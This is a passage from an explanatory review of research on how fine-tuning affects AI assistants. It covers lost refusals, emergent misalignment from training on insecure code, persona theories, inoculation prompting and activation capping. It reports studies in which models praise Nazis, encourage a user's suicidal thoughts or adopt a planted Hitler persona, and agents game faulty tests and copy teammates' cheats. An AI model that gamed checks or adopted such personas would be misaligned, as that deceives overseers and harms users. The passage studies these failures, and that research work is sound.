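| Method | Harmful answers after 100 examples | Harmful answers after 5,000 | MMLU after 5,000 |
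|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |

With Qwen2.5, LoRA kept the rate of harmful answers to 4.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% after 5,000. It also preserved the models' general knowledge. These results seem to favor LoRA for small datasets, but the study doesn't report how well each method taught the new material, so the models may have forgotten less with LoRA because they learned less.

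Bach and colleagues had mixed results with other constraints. A KL penalty like the one in RLHF made almost no difference. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, halved harmful answers in Qwen2.5 but barely helped Llama. O-LoRA, which confines each new task to directions that earlier tasks didn't use, was the strongest alternative to selection, but it lowered Qwen2.5's average task performance from 59.1% to 55.7%. Lower learning rates and larger batches may also help, since Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates and small batches generally made the loss of refusals worse.

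### Testing again after training

None of these methods reliably restores the original level of safety, so Qi and colleagues recommend that developers test every fine-tuned model before releasing it. Their test of 330 requests takes little time compared with training. A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider's service can't rely on the provider's tests of the original model. The decline that Wang and colleagues observed was abrupt, so a model that does well on a safety test halfway through training may still be unsafe when training ends.

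It is uncertain how much of this applies to the leading models of 2026, because apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, these experiments used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues say that larger models, and models trained with full RLHF, may behave differently.

### Whether models stop following instructions

Far fewer studies have measured whether harmless fine-tuning weakens instruction-following itself. It may well last longer than refusals, because most fine-tuning data consists of requests and answers. These examples give the model more practice in following instructions, but a set of ordinary questions gives it no practice in refusing.

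The losses researchers have found mostly concern the form of the answer. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that many fine-tuning methods caused relatively large drops on IFEval, the test with constraints that software can check. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one task, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's answers to IFEval's prompts averaged 572 characters, down from 1,721. A model that tends to give short answers will fail a request for at least 400 words, even if it interprets the request correctly. The paper suggests that shorter answers explain part of the decline, since its other tests were multiple-choice and don't depend on length.

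Training a model to handle images can have a similar effect. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five fine-tuned versions of each, some trained on images and some on text alone. Instruction-following declined in nine of the ten fine-tuned versions. Training on LLaVA-Instruct, a widely used collection of questions about images, caused a marked decline.

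Other kinds of training barely affect the ability. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned from its own corrected attempts at a task instead of imitating someone else's answers. Before this training, it followed all the constraints in 82.5% of IFEval's prompts. After training on three different tasks, the figures were 83.8%, 83.3% and 80.5%. A model's own answers are already probable under its current weights, so they should cause smaller updates than unfamiliar ones. That would fit Bach and colleagues' findings about large gradients and refusals.

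These few results, mostly side measurements in work on other questions, show that a model can pick up the length and format of its latest training data and use them even when the user has asked for something else. None of them shows a model going back to continuing the text of a request, as a base model does.

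## How the training examples leave the assistant's character open

A trained behaviour can also fail when the request is clear and the weights are unchanged, because the situation is unlike any in the training examples. Post-training covers a limited number of situations, so the model has to carry something over from them to all the others. According to one influential account, the persona selection model, the language model carries over a character. If that is right, its behaviour in new situations depends on which character it has learned, and the examples may not have determined that.

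### The argument

Pretraining teaches a base model to write as many different characters, because to continue a story well it has to produce what each person in it would plausibly say. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story about a man whose friend asks him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A believable continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants.

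Post-training supplies a finite set of the assistant's replies, and many characters would have given the same ones. Someone who politely answers questions about cooking and Python may be kind, or may be polite only because the job requires it. Nobody could tell which from those replies alone. In a situation where the two would act differently, what the model does depends on which character its training made more probable.

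Marks and colleagues describe a case in which this matters. Suppose a base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob for that subject. Either would produce the replies in the training data, but a model that learned to write as a lying Alice might also lie about other things.

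Bayes' rule gives a rough mathematical version of the argument:

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) · Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

Here c is a character, P(c) is its probability before post-training, and D is the set of training examples, with prompts xᵢ and replies yᵢ. If two characters assign the same probability to each reply in D, training doesn't change the odds between them, and more data of the same kind can't settle the choice. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights characters, since it also teaches a model some new things.

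Marks and colleagues named the persona selection model in February 2026, but the idea is older, and they credit two pseudonymous writers. One, janus, described language models as simulators of characters in 2022. The other, nostalgebraist, argued in the 2025 essay "the void" that developers had left the assistant badly underspecified from the start, when Anthropic introduced it in fourteen fictional conversations. A model has to fill in the rest, partly from what people have written about AI.

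One experiment shows how a model may fill such a gap. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that. But because the opening words implied a secret goal, the experiment shows only that the model used a stock idea about AI to supply one, and not that the assistant normally has such a goal.

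### Insecure code and broad hostility

A better test is to train a model on a narrow behaviour that suits some characters more than others, then ask it about something else. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment.

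They also trained two control models, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the hostility, since the second control model had learned to write it too.

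According to the persona selection model, the difference comes from what the code implies about its author. Suppose a helpful character starts with a probability of 99% and a malicious one with 1%. The helpful character would put an unrequested flaw in one out of a hundred answers, and the malicious one in half of them. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the malicious character's probability to 34%, and two raise it to 96%. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would write it, so the malicious character's probability stays at 1%.

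How often the hostility appears depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for the interesting answers they produced, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

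| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also got worse after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from the fine-tuning itself.

Smaller models seem much less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. This may be because larger models represent characters in more detail, but the study didn't test that explanation.

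The character changes later than the simple calculation above predicts, in which two examples are enough. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models learned most of the narrow task before they became hostile. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could stop training before any significant misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the new skill. A model can evidently learn a bad habit for a while without changing its character, so fine-tuning isn't simply an update of beliefs about who the assistant is.

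Harmless training examples can also change the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Dubiński and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of the 90 answers would fit many people, but the full set identifies Hitler. When a prompt used the same unusual answer format as those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler about 31% of the time.

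### Evidence from inside the models

If fine-tuning brings out a character from pretraining, researchers should be able to find traces of it in the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such traces by researchers at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair.

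One feature predicted and controlled the misalignment especially well. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The model therefore seems to have been able to play such a character before anyone trained it on bad advice.

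Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. This too made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a score, with no hostile text to imitate. The model sometimes mentioned taking on another identity in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their test questions.

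### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

The control model that learned from requests for flawed code suggests a remedy. A developer who has to train on data that contains a bad behaviour can ask for that behaviour in the prompt. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example of insecure code and left it out when they tested the model. This prevented most of the emergent misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The sentence also worked with two other datasets, one of them about unpopular tastes in art and music. A different prompt that mentioned flaws in the code was also effective, but a control prompt with nearly the same wording and no mention of flaws did not help.

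A simpler experiment shows how selective the method is. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other requests in English, often in capitals. When the prompts mentioned the capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

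Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This explanation is close to the persona account but doesn't require a character, and it also covers the Spanish answers, which are little evidence of anyone's morals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate group whose paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, reached a compatible result. They found that the prompts that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training worked best during it.

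However, the model may still be able to adopt the bad character. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on requests for educational examples of insecure code, this time with GPT-4.1. The model was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were presented as material for a class, which resembled the training prompts. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. When GPT-4.1 had been trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, even a harmless instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented token meant to confine the bad behaviour. Cues that resembled the training prompt increased misalignment even without the token.

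Diluting bad data can hide its effect in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations, the rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4% on standard questions but 25% when the prompt required an answer formatted as a Python string.

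These models have apparently learned different characters for different contexts, so it is too simple to say that training gives the assistant one character. A developer also can't rule out a bad character by testing the model only on ordinary questions.

### The Assistant Axis

A well-chosen character helps only if the model keeps to it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. Each role had five instructions, and the model answered 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that did not fit the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. They also averaged its activity over its ordinary answers.

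The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the average over the roles:

v = mean(activity as the assistant) − mean(activity in other roles)

The axis closely matches the direction along which the roles differed most from one another. This match is stronger evidence that the axis is important than the calculation alone, because any two sets of answers would give some difference. In all three models, the direction of greatest difference ran from characters such as consultants and reviewers to characters such as ghosts and bards, and the default assistant was close to the consultant end.

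The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues pushed the activity of two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described helpful professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. The base version of Gemma also had nearly the same main directions as the post-trained one. However, the base model was given the post-trained model's answers for that comparison, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

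To see what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end during programming and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but hardly predicted the change from the previous turn. The apparent drift may therefore depend more on what users say than on how long the conversation lasts.

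Distance from the assistant end makes harmful answers possible but doesn't determine whether a model gives them. In a separate test, models that started further from that end later answered more harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues then tried to hold the models in place with activation capping. At several layers, they adjusted the activity h whenever its component along the axis fell below a threshold τ:

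h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

Here v has length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of the activity along the axis. Suppose τ is 5 and the component is 3. The minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 5. If the component is 6, the formula leaves the activity unchanged.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that told the models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a reduction of that size would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, which may make the result look somewhat better than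 it would on new ones.

In one conversation without capping, Qwen told a simulated user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed these conversations with capping, Qwen no longer supported the user's delusion, and Llama recognized the distress and suggested that the user contact other people. These are selected cases with simulated users, and none of the three models was a leading one.

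### The example of other agents

Developers now often run models as teams of agents that read one another's work. If one agent breaks a rule, that isn't a good reason for its teammates to break it too. Vaid (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule when a teammate breaks it, using 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Most ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

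Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for their specific inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

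Teammates' work had a larger effect. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

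Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% of agents still cheated, compared with 96% without that line. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on the work. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In one experiment without labels, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

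The agents may have read the accepted cheat as permission. Vaid favours this explanation, and the agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The record also showed them a method that worked, which helps explain why many copied rejected cheats. The results fit less well with the idea that an agent infers its own character from the record. If it did, agents should have copied a cheat most often when it was presented as their own earlier work. But only 72 of 84 agents copied such a cheat, compared with all 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate.

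The effect was mostly temporary. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Training can therefore produce a model that keeps to a norm after seeing a teammate break it, at least in this setting, though Vaid did not establish why this model behaved differently. He used only programming problems with one faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

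### What a character may not explain

Knowing the assistant's character might not be enough to predict everything a model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature that has its own aims and wears the assistant as a mask. In between, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if none of the characters had the goal of keeping users engaged.

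The evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat template, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model might. But some of the assistant's preferences also appear outside its own replies. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a request to help poison a city's water. The model made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning request 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues think each of the views is compatible with such results, in which case the results do little to test any of them.

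Costa and Vicente object that, besides selecting a worse character, harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent distinct people. They had models answer a moral values questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times each. GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers as the same person also became less consistent. Secure code caused much of this inconsistency too, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. The models' MMLU scores did not fall detectably, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to explain the results.

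Heavier reinforcement learning may weaken the account further. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman chess through reinforcement learning alone, without any characters to draw on. As developers spend more on this kind of training, language models could acquire goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues consider this possible, but they did not find that the persona model became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

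More training may also override what the model inferred from its pretraining text, but it would settle the assistant's character only where different characters would act differently in the training situations. If an honest assistant and one that behaves well only when tested would earn the same rewards, those rewards cannot favour one over the other, however long the training continues. Developers would need situations in which the two act differently, and those are the hardest to foresee.

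Finally, people may not have fixed characters either. Replying to nostalgebraist in *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) points out that people speak differently in different company and often change their attitudes to match what they have already done. She suggests that people may partly predict what they will say, based on their own past and the people around them, and then say it. Vaid likewise compares his agents to people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But Kind accepts that emotions and ingrained habits constrain people far more than they do language models, and a person who spends years writing careless code rarely becomes hostile to humanity as a result.

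## Teaching instruction-following during pretraining

Assistants learn to follow instructions late in training and from relatively little data, which may be part of why the behaviour is fragile. Researchers have therefore tried to teach it during pretraining. To count as a cleaner method, this would have to meet four conditions. The model would have to learn the behaviour in the main stage of training and lose little of its other ability. The behaviour would have to hold up better than it does now to changes in wording, further training, and situations unlike the training examples. The advantage would also have to last as models grow, since the leading assistants run on large models.

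The fair comparison for a model taught to follow instructions during pretraining is a model given ordinary pretraining and then ordinary post-training. Beating an untuned base model proves little, because a good prompt can also improve on the base model's performance.

### Adding exercises to documents

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, added instruction-response pairs to some ordinary web text. They first fine-tuned a base model, Mistral-7B, on existing datasets in which a passage comes with tasks and correct responses. The tuned model, which they call an instruction synthesizer, reads a new passage and writes about five such pairs based on it. They ran it on 40 million of their 200 million texts, producing 200 million pairs. The pairs contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with roughly 100 billion tokens of raw text.

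They then pretrained new models on the mixture, in which some documents ended with exercises. The loss covered every token, including the instructions, so this was still next-token prediction.

With the same number of training tokens, the average score on nine standard tests rose from 45.1% to 46.6% for a model with 500 million parameters and from 48.6% to 49.7% for one with 1.3 billion. The gains are modest, and the tests cover knowledge and common sense, so they don't measure whether a model carries out requests.

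In a fairer comparison, Cheng and colleagues instruction-tuned two 500-million-parameter models on Flan data, one pretrained with the exercises and one without. The model pretrained with exercises soon scored higher and kept improving. But the only test was MMLU, where both models started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing. MMLU also consists of exam questions, which are a poor measure of instruction-following.

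The exercises also contained errors. GPT-4 judged 77.5% of the responses accurate in a sample of the general data, and 69.8% in a separate set about finance.

### Replacing documents with instructions and answers

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) went further and trained models only on instructions and answers, which they built from ordinary pretraining documents in four steps.

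The researchers first made templates from about 21.5 million queries that people had written. Nearly all the queries came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and a collection of search queries, and about 1.2 million came from conversations with chatbots. The researchers removed harmful queries and any that overlapped with common tests. A small language model then replaced the specific parts of each query with a description. For example, "What effects does diabetes have?" becomes a question about the effects of a medical or psychological condition. This produced about 18 million templates, each with a description of the kind of document that could answer it.

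Next, they matched documents to templates. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts get similar vectors. A single vector for a long document blurs its parts together, so the researchers computed five more, each centred on a different place in the text:

vₖ = Σ wₖₜ hₜ, where wₖₜ ∝ exp( −½ ( (t − cₖ) / 0.05T )² ) and cₖ = kT/6

Here hₜ is the vector for the token at position t, T is the length of the document, and k runs from 1 to 5. In a document of 600 tokens, the centres are at tokens 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. A token 60 places from a centre gets about 14% of the centre token's weight. Software compared these vectors with those of the template descriptions and chose six sufficiently similar templates for each document, favouring a mix of short and long templates like that in real chatbot queries.

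In the third step, another small model filled in the template and wrote an answer. At least 80% of the answer had to be copied from the document, though the model could add a few opening words. To save computation, the model wrote only the beginning and end of each excerpt, and a program copied the rest. One document was a mailing-list message in which people argued about how often someone with diabetes should floss. The answer, about the effects of diabetes, opens with a few new words and then repeats the message's sentence about gum disease and tooth loss, including its misspellings.

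Finally, a judge model with 3.8 billion parameters scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept pairs that scored at least 4. They also limited the combined length of each document's pairs to the length of the document, which left about three pairs per document. Training on the pairs therefore used as many tokens as training on the original text.

The larger of their two datasets contains about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. The instructions vary less in type. A language model classed only 6.4% of the templates as tasks, such as writing a critique, and the rest as simple questions. About half the instructions came from the search queries. The models were therefore trained much more on answering questions than on anything else.

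### Results against untuned models

Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on two collections of web text, one of 23 billion tokens, which they went through four times, and one of 300 billion. They compared their method with standard pretraining and with earlier ways of rewriting the same documents. MixEval combines questions from many academic tests, and MT-Bench-101 gives answers to realistic requests a score out of 10. The last column shows how often AlpacaEval's automatic judge picked the FineInstructions model's answer over that of the model in that row.

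| Training data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 17.8% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| FineInstructions | 31.7% | 2.8 | |
| **300 billion tokens** | | | |
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Questions and answers added | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
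| Mixture of rewriting methods | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | |

FineInstructions did best on every measure in the table, but it was trained to answer requests, and none of the models it beat had been through instruction tuning. The researchers gave the model trained on original documents each request between the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:" and let it continue. They report that all the models responded in a reasonable form, so the baselines were usable even without instruction tuning.

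Earlier results suggest that ordinary tuning could close much of the gap, and a thousand examples added after standard pretraining might well have done as much as the new method. In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, a base model won only 2.4% of comparisons with a copy of itself tuned on a thousand examples. The model trained on original documents did better against FineInstructions, winning 36.4% of comparisons. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the numbers are only loosely comparable.

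The detailed MixEval results support the same conclusion. On the larger collection, standard pretraining scored 20.4% on TriviaQA's factual questions, and FineInstructions scored 20.9%. The gains came mostly from tests that supply a passage or a list of options. Scores rose from 13.6% to 38.0% on DROP, a reading test, and from 28.0% to 45.2% on MMLU. A base model can fail such questions because it doesn't use the prompt as intended, a problem that instruction tuning can also correct. On the smaller collection, however, TriviaQA scores rose from 3.2% to 13.2%, so the new format may help a model absorb facts when it has little text to learn from.

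### Size and cost

The researchers repeated the experiment with smaller and larger models, using the 300 billion tokens.

| Parameters | MixEval, standard | MixEval, FineInstructions | MT-Bench-101, standard | MT-Bench-101, FineInstructions | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 18.5% | 31.9% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 65.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 24.0% | 33.0% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 63.6% |
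| 7 billion | 33.0% | 42.6% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 59.0% |

FineInstructions' advantage on MixEval was about as large at 7 billion parameters as at 1.8 billion. Its advantage on realistic requests shrank, and its lead on MT-Bench-101 disappeared at 7 billion. The method still saved a lot of computation, since the 1.8-billion-parameter FineInstructions model tied with the 7-billion-parameter standard model on AlpacaEval. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the win rate would level off or keep falling towards 50%.

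Patel and colleagues did not measure perplexity on ordinary text, and they concede that standard pretraining probably does better on it. Their models also tend to write long answers and give short ones a low probability, which could make it hard for them to follow a request for a one-word reply. Mathematics makes up 0.58% of the instructions and code 0.25%, so a developer of a modern assistant would have to add a lot of other data.

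The method also depends on the post-training it might replace. Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, wrote the examples used to train the smaller models, and the smaller models that filled in the templates were also fine-tuned assistants. The rule about copied text limits how much of the models' own writing enters the data. Cheng and colleagues avoided using a finished assistant but still needed supervised fine-tuning to make their synthesizer.

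Neither experiment measured how well the behaviour survives a paraphrase, further training or an unfamiliar situation. Better answers don't show that it will, since the tuned Qwen2.5 ordinarily wrote thorough answers but wrote much thinner ones under trivial constraints. The researchers removed harmful queries from the FineInstructions data, so it contains few refusals, the behaviour that further training damages most. A developer would still have to teach refusals separately.

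### Whether early examples survive later training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested one kind of robustness directly. They pretrained small models on web text, post-trained them on a second dataset and then fine-tuned them on a third, as a customer might. In some runs they mixed part of the second dataset into pretraining as well. They then measured how well the final model still predicted the second dataset:

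L_ret = L(θ_ft; D_post)

Here θ_ft stands for the weights after the last stage, D_post is held-out text from the post-training data, and L is the loss. A lower L_ret means the model has forgotten less.

In one experiment, models were post-trained on text about music until they stopped improving, then trained on text about chemistry. Mixing music text into pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after post-training. After the chemistry training, however, models pretrained on more music text had forgotten less about music, a benefit that a developer who tested only before release would have missed.

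Those models had been trained on more music in total, so the researchers also compared models trained on the same amount. With 300 million tokens of music, for example, they could put 75 million in pretraining and 225 million in post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division puts some of the data in each stage. They suggest that early exposure lets a model store an ability in more specialized features, which later training disturbs less.

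Two of the four dataset combinations used FLAN's instructions for post-training and chemistry or music for the last stage. In these, too, early exposure improved the trade-off between remembering the instructions and learning the new material. But the main experiments used models with only 135 million parameters, and some further ones used models with 1 billion. The researchers measured loss because models this small do little better than chance on most tasks. A lower loss on FLAN's answers doesn't show that a model will obey a new request, and the experiments did not involve refusals.

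The result broadly fits Ji and colleagues' account of elasticity, in which a behaviour trained on more data should be harder to dislodge. The behaviour may not need much more data. Even 300 million tokens would be only about 3% of the 10 billion used to pretrain the smaller models.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison missing from the FineInstructions experiments, but for reasoning rather than instruction-following. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For some of the models, a fifth of the data was questions with worked answers in mathematics, science and code. They then gave all the models supervised fine-tuning on examples of this kind. The model that had not seen such examples in pretraining did not catch up, even with more fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the other models led it by 19% on expert-level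 tests.

They too found a delayed benefit from adding a small amount of high-quality data to a varied pretraining mixture, which had little effect at first but gave another 4% gain after fine-tuning. Early examples can therefore give a model an advantage that later tuning doesn't erase. It is less clear whether this is true of following instructions, because a base model seems to need far less data for that than for difficult mathematics.

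### Instruction data in current base models

Many developers already train on instruction data before post-training begins. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of how to identify a model's training data, the pool of text for OLMo 2's midtraining included 17.0 billion tokens from FLAN. That is about ten times as many tokens as in all of OLMo 2's post-training, though the developers trained on samples from the pool. Ettinger and colleagues used FLAN examples for 5.0% of Olmo 3's midtraining data and chat examples from an earlier post-training dataset for another 1.1%. Together, these examples came to about 6 billion tokens.

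They tested a mixture with and without its instruction data and written-out reasoning. Including both raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7, and scores rose in every group of tests. Since they removed the two kinds of data together, the result doesn't show how much the instruction data contributed.

They also found that when the chat examples included a chat template's special markers, the base model began to produce those markers in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 49.4% to zero, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answer. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46.0%. The developers settled on blank lines between messages and introduced the markers only in post-training, during supervised fine-tuning.

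A little instruction data can make a base model look much more capable. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes finishing the pretraining of one partly trained model in two ways, with and without 7% instruction data. The instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU, enough to reorder public rankings according to the report. The developers released both versions so that others could take this into account. *UltraBERT* (2026) describes a similar effect in an encoder, a model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. With 2.5% instruction data in pretraining, the encoder followed instructions to some extent without any tuning.

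The practice extends to very large models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA pretrained a model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA has also published a dataset of 336 billion tokens in this style for pretraining, and *EngGPT2* (2026) added it to its own model's data to improve instruction-following and reasoning.

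NVIDIA still post-trained the model. It went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, with room for up to about 70 billion tokens, and then reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data included about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages. Instruction examples in pretraining apparently prepare a model for post-training but don't replace it.

This makes the distinction between a base model and an assistant less clear. When a recent base model answers a question or refuses a harmful request, it may be drawing on instruction data from its own pretraining, so comparing it with its tuned version can understate the effect of instruction data. Including instruction data in pretraining also means that today's models already partly meet the first condition for a cleaner method. They don't provide a clean test of the other conditions, because their developers changed many things at once and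 still relied on post-training.

### Reinforcement learning before the end of pretraining

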